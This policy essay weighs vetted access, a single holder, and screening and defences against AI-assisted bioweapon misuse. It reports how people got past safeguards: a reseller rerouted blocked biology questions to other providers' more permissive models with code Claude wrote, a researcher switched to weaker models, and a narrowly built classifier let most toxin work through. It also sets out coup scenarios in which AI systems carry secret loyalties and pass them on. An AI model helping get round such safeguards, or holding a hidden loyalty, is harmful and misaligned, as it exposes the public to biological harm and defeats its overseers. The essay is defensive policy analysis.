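Companies that use refusals, classifiers and monitoring mostly infer a user's purpose from what they type, whereas vetted access requires evidence about the user before they can use the model. The clearest example of vetted access so far is OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery.

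OpenAI began offering GPT‑Rosalind to approved business customers in the United States on 16 April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. In one test, the model predicted what unpublished RNA sequences would do, and the best of its ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. On 11 September, OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide.

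OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, requires an organisation to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. The organisation must also have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person responsible for safety. The person who submits the form must pass a government ID check and provide basic information about the business.

These checks should stop most lone amateurs and impostors. But OpenAI leaves much of the vetting of individuals to the customer, who decides which employees have a legitimate need for the model and removes their access when that need ends. A careless customer could undo OpenAI's vetting, and an approved employee with bad intentions might never be noticed.

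In its safety document for the 5.5 version, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026), OpenAI says that vetted access is the primary safeguard and that it trained the model "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries". The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. However, OpenAI does not block its unsafe answers in real time with the automatic monitors it uses for its more widely available flagship models. Instead, it looks for signs of misuse with classifiers, account information and sometimes specialist review, and can then restrict or withdraw access.

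This should deter people whose names and employers OpenAI already knows. It is much weaker against someone who needs only one answer, because OpenAI can close the account but can't take back what the user has read.

OpenAI places GPT-Rosalind-5.5 above the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability on its own risk scale, but below "Critical". The company compared it with GPT-5.5, the general model from which it built the specialised one:

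| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Linking changes in real laboratory protocols to their results | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| Applied life sciences research | 63.4% | 58.8% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% |

The largest gain is on a test of tacit knowledge, the kind of help that might matter most to an attacker. The slightly lower virology score fits OpenAI's statement that it did not specifically train the model on virology. On most of these tests, though, GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.5 are fairly close, so a vetted scientist seems to gain less from extra ability than from getting answers that GPT-5.5 would refuse or block. Vetting GPT-Rosalind's users therefore protects only part of the capability, and OpenAI still depends on refusals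 and classifiers to guard the rest in GPT-5.5.

Anthropic makes the same trade-off with a single model. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted users and has safeguards designed to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists who want the next version's advanced capabilities to a verification programme.

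Vetting takes time to set up, which delays research. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, reported that biologists and chemists still had to use the company's weaker Opus models. Anthropic was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos, but had only just enrolled the first participants. Small groups probably face the highest barriers because, unlike large drug companies, independent researchers and laboratories in poor countries may have no compliance staff or secure systems.

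### Giving defenders access first

Vetted access can also give people working on defences a capability before everyone else has it. OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense for this purpose in late May 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The company pays for approved developers to use GPT-Rosalind in work such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks and screening DNA orders. It also gives access to selected US and allied government bodies that work on public health or biodefence.

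OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several early participants. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model in systems that assess whether DNA orders, including those for new designs, could be dangerous. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, is studying how AI could help its scientists find promising medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to speed up its work on epidemic threats. These are mostly plans and early trials, so it is too soon to say how much protection they add. But if only one actor could use the model, organisations as varied as these would have to work through that actor.

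Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October, applies the same idea at national scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to the government's description, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, with access through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, along with access to its models and technical support. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its own biological models. The lab will be an independent non-profit and will first work on detecting threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

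*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google* (Reid, 2026) describes the British strategy as an attempt to be an "honest broker" that monitors and regulates AI. That role may become harder if AI companies provide up to two-thirds of the biosecurity lab's initial support, mostly as credit for using their products. But the lab can draw on several developers, so it would still have some support if one withdrew.

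### Anthropic's five cases

The best public evidence of how these layers work in practice comes from five biological cases in Anthropic's misuse report, published in September. In three of them, Anthropic's models had already given substantial help before the company found and banned the accounts, though news headlines described the work as blocked or disrupted. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of their countries and institutions.

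The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work might help vaccine developers, but it could also produce a more dangerous virus, and the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted governments and other AI companies.

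The reseller was back within days, and its developer changed the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer presented the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit documents that described the changes to the virus in more innocent terms.

In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Classifiers blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model could have given. The classifiers seem to have reduced the quality of the help, but they did not stop the project.

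In the third, a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. It took about an hour, and Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The classifier did not intervene, because the application focused on weakening the virus. Opus 5 also takes over when the classifier blocks a biology question to Fable 5, so how much that block protects depends on how much harm someone could do with Opus 5.

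The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules could cause paralysis. Another researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. The classifier let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic had built it to stop beginners from making known weapons. The earlier protections that Anthropic introduced as a precaution with Claude Opus 4 had a similarly narrow focus.

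Only the first investigation clearly began with a biology classifier. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer the service. Had the scientists worked in a permitted country, they would not have broken that rule, and the classifier was already letting most of their work through. The five detected cases also can't show how many others Anthropic missed. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses.

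The cases show a weakness in vetted access, because the users were working scientists, several of them on state-supported programmes. Many would have passed a check that they were real virologists at real institutes. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that vetted programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably detect the intent behind expert research. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it also published a good deal of evidence that its own safeguards had failed.

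To work against such users, vetting would have to cover the institution and its sponsors as well as the person. The military institute in the first case would then be an obvious reason for refusal. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), former US defence official Andy Weber goes further, calling for such tools to be limited to trusted researchers and denied to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. This rule would be simple to state, but it would exclude a lot of harmless work, including most of the 35 efforts that Anthropic found.

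Even an honest applicant can be wrong about their project's purpose. Anthropic points to the Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If an AI company had interviewed them, they could have given reassuring answers without lying.

### The least careful provider

The main objection to many providers is that an attacker needs only one of them to fail. Suppose that ten companies offer equally capable models. Nine have safeguards that miss 1% of harmful requests, and the tenth's safeguards miss half. An attacker who tries each company once has about a 54% chance of getting an answer. If one of the careful companies were the only provider, the chance would be 1%.

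The reseller in the first of Anthropic's cases exploited this difference by moving biology questions to more permissive models. For those questions, Anthropic's stricter safeguards mainly changed which company supplied the answer. The bird flu researcher did something similar within one company by using its older models, so a single holder would also have to guard or retire its older systems.

Nothing yet forces the least careful companies to improve. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary. Open-weight models can fall outside these safeguards altogether.

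Supporters of many providers reply that a government that can forbid all but one company from developing a capability could instead require every company to use classifiers and check its customers. If all ten companies in the example met the 1% standard, the attacker's chance would fall from 54% to about 10%. That is still about ten times the risk from one careful provider, because the attacker can try ten companies. The risk would be lower if the companies warned one another about banned users quickly enough to stop later attempts, or if a request that failed at one company usually failed at the others.

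A ban on development would probably be easier to verify than common rules, because inspectors would look for huge training projects rather than judge whether each company's classifier works. Common rules would therefore need shared tests, and companies would have to disclose how many dangerous requests their safeguards miss and how many harmless ones they block.

Current practice falls well short of that. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it let outside reviewers examine a similar version for other dangers. OpenAI invites some outside testing through a $50,000 bounty programme for vetted people who try to break its biological safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. But a company that designs its own test and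 chooses the testers can't easily show that it is safer than its rivals.

Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the US government to review new models and set safety standards, replacing the current voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do this. In Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发 专家：知识门槛正在降低*, the Australian public health researcher David Heslop likewise calls company safeguards only a first line of defence and says governments need to pass laws. In the same article, the computational biologist David Kainer warns that overly strict limits could obstruct useful research, because harmful and legitimate projects often use similar analytical methods.

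National rules would not cover foreign providers, and one permissive foreign service could undo much of the benefit. Restricting the capability to a single holder has the same weakness, and to fix it, other governments would have to give up the capability themselves and rely on whoever kept it. International rules would instead require them to stop their companies from helping people make biological weapons, which most governments probably want anyway.

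## The case for guarding materials and strengthening defences

Both a monopoly and common rules for AI companies become much less effective once someone outside them has an equally capable model. Some researchers expect this to happen whatever governments do, so they would put most of the effort into guarding materials and strengthening defences. An attacker with excellent instructions still needs materials and equipment, and a contagious disease has to spread before it can kill 100,000 people. Governments can intervene at both points without knowing whether the attacker used AI, or which model.

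A researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering takes roughly this view in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. The article accepts that AI tools already outperform experts at some design tasks, but argues that nobody can use them to manufacture a virus without vital parts of the biology supply chain. It therefore treats the near-term danger as similar to that of natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and argues that defence depends mainly on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses.

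### Why restriction gets harder with time

The fullest argument against relying on restriction is Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), a reply to the nonproliferation part of "Superintelligence Strategy". Toner agrees that AI could make mass-casualty attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she thinks trying to keep capable models from most people indefinitely would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

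Her reason is that the cost of matching an older AI model's performance falls quickly, even though the best model keeps getting more expensive to build because developers use more computing power.

Toner therefore separates two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whatever systems are most advanced at the time, and a government can pursue it by watching a few enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is a specific level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a dangerous virus. Preventing bioweapons is a fixed-capability problem because the ability an attacker needs doesn't rise as models improve.

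Suppose a model first reaches the dangerous level at a cost of $100 million, and the cost of matching it then falls tenfold every two years. Matching it would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. A regulator that began by inspecting a handful of companies would end up having to inspect thousands of small firms and university departments, and eventually private individuals. This rate of decline is plausible. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and a company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

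Toner compares this with an imaginary nuclear technology in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the advanced plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. In AI, she says, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

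The uranium comparison is a good argument against permanent restriction but a much weaker one against short-term restriction, because the inspectors in that story do quite well for the first few years.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner accepts that a delay is useful. She criticises supporters of open models who argue only that restriction would be draconian and wouldn't work, because that leaves the underlying danger in place. Her alternative is for governments to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the period before a new capability becomes widely available, when they know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

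For biology, she suggests vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and more screening of DNA orders. She adds that she is not a biosecurity expert and that this list is only a sketch.

Developers could lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a while before anyone releases an open equivalent. Better forecasting of dangerous capabilities would also help by letting preparation start sooner. Toner observes that many people who call for nonproliferation want something similar when she presses them. They want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders time to prepare. Her disagreement with supporters of a temporary monopoly is therefore fairly small, but she disagrees much more with anyone who expects a single holder to keep a dangerous biological capability for decades.

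She limits the argument to misuse. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, so her essay is not a reply to people who want a single developer mainly to prevent that.

She also admits that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil, she is pessimistic about society's chances. Even if threats arrive one at a time, a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models more dangerous, or the defences could prove too hard to build. She still thinks that making the most of the buffer is a better aim than restricting access.

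Her concession is serious because she thought the buffer for one capability had already begun. She judged that by 2025 people could clearly foresee models that would help novices make known pathogens.

Suppose that the defences take four years to build but the capability spreads after one, and that the risk of a catastrophic attack is 5% a year from then until the defences are ready. Over those three years, the risk adds up to about 14%. Delaying the spread by a year would lower it to just under 10%. Starting work on the defences a year earlier would have the same effect, without anyone having to control who has the model.

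### Living with a capability that has spread

Bernardi and colleagues give a more general account of how society can respond. They trace harm from AI through five stages: someone develops a capability, others gain access to it, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Restricting a capability to one actor targets the first two stages, as do refusals, classifiers and vetted access. Adaptation, in their sense, begins at the stage of use and assumes the capability has spread.

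Adaptation can make harmful use more difficult or costly (avoidance), prevent that use from causing the initial harm (defence), or limit the damage that follows (remedy). The paper's examples concern elections, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but the same categories apply to biology. Screening DNA orders is avoidance. Cleaner indoor air is a defence, since it could stop a released virus from infecting its first victims, and vaccinating people after an outbreak has begun is a remedy.

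Acting early can make an outbreak much easier to contain because cases grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, health officials who notice an outbreak 20 days sooner will find one-sixteenth as many cases. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.5 others, any combination of masks, ventilation and vaccination that cuts transmission by more than 60% will make the outbreak shrink. These measures work equally well against natural pandemics, which no restriction on AI would prevent. They help much less against toxins and other agents that don't spread from person to person.

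Better preparation also lets a society keep more of AI's benefits, such as help with virology for students and scientists. But Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more hostile to restriction. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a government intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses the normal process of governing. Requiring that only one actor hold biological AI would meet the first two criteria, and doing so by presidential emergency order would also meet the third.

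Kapoor and Narayanan expect such interventions to grow. Nuclear nonproliferation took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was easier because weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known. They argue that a government trying to keep a capability from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models and then even ordinary access to closed ones. They ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop, which is a reasonable request of anyone who proposes a single holder.

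They would invest instead in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. A policy that relies entirely on restricting AI could fail after a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected other defences. For biology, they recommend better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and exercises in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls.

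The historical evidence for resilience comes mostly from cybersecurity, where powerful tools for finding software flaws spread freely and defenders used them to make fixes. Nobody can update human immune systems overnight, as a software company can with millions of computers. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes an August 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, which concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. Resilience is therefore a doubtful replacement for restriction, though still a valuable addition to it.

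Governments also have a poor record of investing in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this partly to politics, because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while the executive branch can restrict a few AI companies by itself. That convenience is part of the appeal of limiting dangerous capabilities to one actor, but it has no bearing on whether doing so would reduce the risk.

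### Screening orders for DNA

The most prominent physical control is synthesis screening. Laboratories order synthetic DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, or make it themselves on a benchtop machine. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. It needs to do both, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, American guidance asked manufacturers of benchtop machines to build in an equivalent check that would run before the machine made anything.

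Most screening looks for resemblance to known threats, and AI has made that less reliable. A 2025 study in *Science* reported that open-source protein design software could produce variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening tools did not reliably catch. The researchers then repaired the weakness, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). The Washington Times (2025) credits a Microsoft team with both the discovery and the repair. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* reports that the repaired tools caught about 97%, but it is a machine-compiled reference page and so a weak source for the figure.

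The other 3% is not the chance that an attack would succeed, because a designed protein may not work, and one protein is far less than a pandemic virus. The study matters more as an example of adaptation, because defenders used new design tools to find a flaw and then fixed it. They could do this because the tools were available to them, as they were to attackers.

A list of dangerous organisms becomes less useful as designs move further from anything in nature. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that static lists won't be enough once people can design novel organisms fairly easily, though it notes that such design is well beyond today's most advanced AI systems. One answer is to screen for what a sequence does instead of what it looks like. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that an American standard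 was due to make that change on 13 October 2026, but that eleven days beforehand the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed to apply it.

Even a company that understands a new sequence may not know why someone designed it. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose a tamper-evident record of how each design came about, which the designer could submit with the order. They think the technology is ready. The harder problems are that no institution exists to run the system, that it would burden some researchers more than others, and that few organisations have the staff to review the records.

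### The new American rules

American policy on screening synthetic DNA orders shows how slowly even a fairly popular defence can arrive. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy back to voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024, the White House published a framework under which scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened orders. A presidential order of 5 May 2025 then told officials to revise or replace that framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records. They had 90 days to do so, but more than 400 days later the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the White House whether a new version existed.

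The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, it requires everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers, which must check both customers and sequences. 王 (2026) reports in the China Science Daily article *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the rules take effect in stages over 340 days. The last of them should therefore apply by October 2027, when, by Toner's reckoning, the buffer for known pathogens will have been running for more than two years.

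Biosecurity experts gave the policy cautious praise. In 王's account, Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worries that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to implement it, has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the rules to make misuse harder, but says some of the key wording is vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that they apply only in the United States and don't require anyone to replace the benchtop machines already in laboratories. She considers screening necessary, but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

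The policy's biggest gap is that it binds only scientists with federal money, and a would-be attacker is much less likely than a university virologist to have a federal grant. The rules will therefore protect the public mainly if suppliers decide to screen all their customers, as Esvelt hopes they will.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to require screening directly. A Senate bill from January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The idea has unusually broad support, with life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials calling in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping (HEAL Security, *Open Letter*).

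In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) reports that Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing parallel screening initiatives. She suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. A single holder of an AI capability would have no such incentive to offer its rivals. It would also need them to give up a product, whereas screening only requires suppliers to sell theirs more carefully.

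Screening would be far from complete even if it went well. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the companies that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would recognise a dangerous order. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want attackers to be unable to tell which suppliers would not. They also want legitimate customers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily. AI companies have struggled to keep their biology safeguards from obstructing legitimate users.

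### Which attackers can be stopped, and which deterred

RAND's nine-part strategy combines screening and outbreak defences with limits on access to AI, but it addresses a much larger disaster than the one at issue here. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast interview with Guerra, gives the strategy's threshold as ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, which makes that threshold about 70 million deaths, or 700 times the one used here for catastrophic misuse. She notes that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people.

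The analysts sorted possible attackers into six profiles, according to ScholarPeer. These range from an individual or small group with few resources to a near-peer state, whose AI and life sciences research is close to America's. Attackers who are easier to block can be harder to deter. An ideologically driven group may not fear punishment, but it has to get its information and materials from others. A state can often supply its own, but it has more to lose if others find out what it did.

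Deterrence can work by convincing attackers that they will probably fail or be punished. Early warning and rapid vaccination make failure look more likely, which is why RAND counts public health preparations as deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Punishment depends on identifying the attacker. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, believes that investigators are still not fully ready to do this and that AI might one day design agents that existing methods can't trace.

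RAND's scheme helps show where restricting dangerous AI capabilities to one actor would be useful. The restriction blocks access, so it would work best against individuals and small groups, the same attackers that controls on materials affect. It would do little against a near-peer state that can build its own models.

The strategy does centralise information about suspicious behaviour. A person preparing an attack might deal with several AI companies, DNA suppliers and equipment sellers, each of which would see only an ambiguous sign. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the report's proposal for a shared system that could combine these signs. This would give many providers one advantage of a monopoly, a single view of each customer, without restricting the capability to one actor. But companies would also have to pass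 a good deal of information about legitimate researchers to a central body.

The time needed to build defences is harder to reconcile with Toner's argument. ScholarPeer reports that the most difficult of the nine defences take more than four years to build. Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available models are currently at most a few months behind the frontier. If both are right, the hardest defences will be ready years after the capability has spread, so anyone who wants them also has a reason to want that spread delayed for longer.

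There may be a little more time than this comparison suggests. Guerra told Axios in August that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, so the buffer for those capabilities has not started. Some defences are also much quicker to set up than others. A government can buy masks this year, even if a shared warning system takes until the 2030s.

### Would a single holder slow the defenders?

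People who work on biodefence want to use AI. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* recommends investing in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines and treatments, tracing the source of attacks, and screening that adapts to new threats.

Many biologists already have to work without the strongest models. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. But Axios reports that the company did not make this ability generally available in its most capable model, because it could also help someone develop a bioweapon. Guerra acknowledges the tension and favours tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the data and tools with the most potential for misuse.

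Supporters of a single holder can reply that it could give defenders access first, as OpenAI and Anthropic do through their vetted-access programmes. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan consider programmes for cyber defenders important but insufficient, since schools, hospitals and power grids also need protection.

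Giving only a limited group of defenders access to dangerous AI capabilities should work better in biology than in cybersecurity, because a vaccine that one laboratory develops can protect people everywhere, while every hospital has to secure its own computers.

The holder would still have to guess who will make the useful discoveries. Suppose that 1,000 research groups would together produce five important defensive advances a year if they all had the model. A holder that admitted 50 of them at random could expect one advance every four years. If the 50 strongest groups made half of the advances, and the holder picked exactly those groups, it could expect two or three a year. Choosing well would prevent much of the loss, but newcomers would be the hardest to recognise. A holder might have overlooked Radical Numerics, a startup that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered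 pathogens without an internet connection.

Once outsiders can use the model, though, the arrangement is vetted access with only one provider. If the holder shared only its results, the size of its staff would limit how much defensive work got done.

Still, exclusive control wouldn't cripple biological defence. Masks, ventilation and spare hospital capacity don't depend on advanced AI models. Scientists can already design an mRNA vaccine in days, as EA Crux Project notes. Testing, making and distributing it take much longer, so a monopoly on better design tools would do little to delay that kind of vaccine. Exclusive control would do more harm to detection and screening, where defenders have to keep up with whatever attackers can design. The Microsoft team found the flaw in DNA screening because it could use the same kind of software as an attacker.

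## The case that a single holder is itself a danger

Even a well-meaning single holder would slow work on defences. A holder that abused its position could do much more harm. The holder, or someone on its staff, could use the capability to make a biological weapon. Or, if the capability were part of a very advanced general AI system, a small group could use the rest of that system to seize political power. A seizure of power would not count as bioweapon misuse, so a monopoly could prevent every bioweapon attack and still leave the world worse off.

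### Misuse by the holder

A monopoly keeps outsiders away from a dangerous model, but insiders still have it, often without the safeguards that customers face. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the effects of very advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write that employees of AI companies already use versions with few guardrails. They expect companies to limit this access as models become more dangerous, but doubt that the limits would bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use to save time, or a head of state, who could cite national security.

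In the earlier example of 100 employees, requiring two of them to act together kept the total yearly risk to about 0.005%. Exempting the chief executive from that rule would add 0.01%, about twice the risk from all the other employees combined, even if the chief executive is no more dangerous than anyone else.

When the holder is a state, its leaders may want biological weapons themselves. Past state biological weapons programmes needed many scientists, any of whom could refuse to take part or reveal the work. Forethought describes people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history, and warns that AI systems could remove it by replacing the people. The same reasoning applies to a weapons laboratory, though the check is weak when most of the staff don't realise they are working on weapons, as at Biopreparat.

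Exclusive access could also make a biological weapon more attractive to a state. A contagious disease normally threatens the country that releases it, but a government with the only tool that could design a matching vaccine might hope to protect its own people. Relying on that would be reckless, because vaccines take time to make and distribute, and viruses change as they spread. Still, a government would have less reason to consider such a weapon if its rivals could design the same vaccine.

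### How one project concentrates power

The political objection applies even if nobody at the holder is interested in biology. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a rough research note by Hadshar, Davidson and others, updated in March 2025. It compares several leading AI developers in the United States and its allies with a single merged project. China would have its own developers in both cases, so a single holder for the whole world would have even fewer rivals than the merged project.

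Competing developers have the expertise to notice wrongdoing at another company and an incentive to expose it. They also have to sell good products soon and fairly cheaply, or customers go elsewhere. A merged project would face neither pressure. Everyone outside the project would probably have weaker AI, and so be less able to resist or bargain with whoever ran it.

The project would also grow closer to the government. Forethought points out that one project could get the President's attention far more easily than five could, because there is only one President. The project would gain state resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

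Good design could reduce these problems. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But the authors consider such rules less robust than real competition, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A government that controlled the project could drop a rule more easily than a company could ignore a rival.

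Forethought's overall verdict is that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralising is probably net bad because of concentrated power, and it tells anyone who is very confident of the opposite that they shouldn't be. It also thinks that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. The authors list several ways their guess could be wrong:

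- Only a single project might be able to protect its models from theft.
- Governments might fail to regulate a harmful race between several western developers.
- China might not speed up much in response, so that merging would lengthen the American lead and ease the race.
- Someone might find robust ways for a single project to sell advanced AI widely and keep the risk of a coup low.
- The danger from an AI takeover, or from the spread of world-ending technologies, might outweigh the danger from concentrated power.
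- A very good single project might become achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects might be bad.
- Centralisation might be inevitable, which would make the comparison pointless.

The condition about world-ending technologies bears most directly on bioweapons. The authors doubt that it holds but say they haven't modelled it, and a calculation shows how much the size of the attack matters. Suppose that a lasting dictatorship would be 100 times as bad as an attack that kills 100,000 people. A monopoly that cut the yearly chance of such an attack by one percentage point would do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of dictatorship by more than 0.01 points. If the attack killed a billion people, it would be 100 times as bad as the dictatorship, and the same one-point cut would justify almost any increase in the risk of dictatorship. The ratio of 100 is invented,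 and people with different values will choose very different ratios.

### From exclusive access to a coup

Concentrated power becomes most dangerous when the people who have it no longer need anyone's cooperation. Even dictators still depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Very advanced AI could remove that protection by replacing the soldiers.

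The report describes three ways this could lead to a coup. Leaders could openly insist on AI systems that obey them personally, for example by demanding that military robots follow the commander-in-chief even when an order is illegal. An executive at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. These would pass that loyalty on to the systems they helped build, until an army unknowingly bought robots that answered to the executive. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a political campaign that no opponent could match.

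Exclusive access makes both kinds of loyalty easier to arrange. If one project is far ahead, outside auditors may not understand its methods well enough to find a hidden loyalty, and the project's own AI auditors might share that loyalty. The government and the army would also depend on a single supplier, so one compromised design could affect every system they used. If several developers were equally capable, one developer's systems could monitor another's.

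All of this requires AI far beyond what existed when Forethought published the report in April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies rely heavily on AI. Forethought also sees a serious risk of coups with several leading companies. A monopoly would increase that risk, more so the further the holder is ahead of everyone else.

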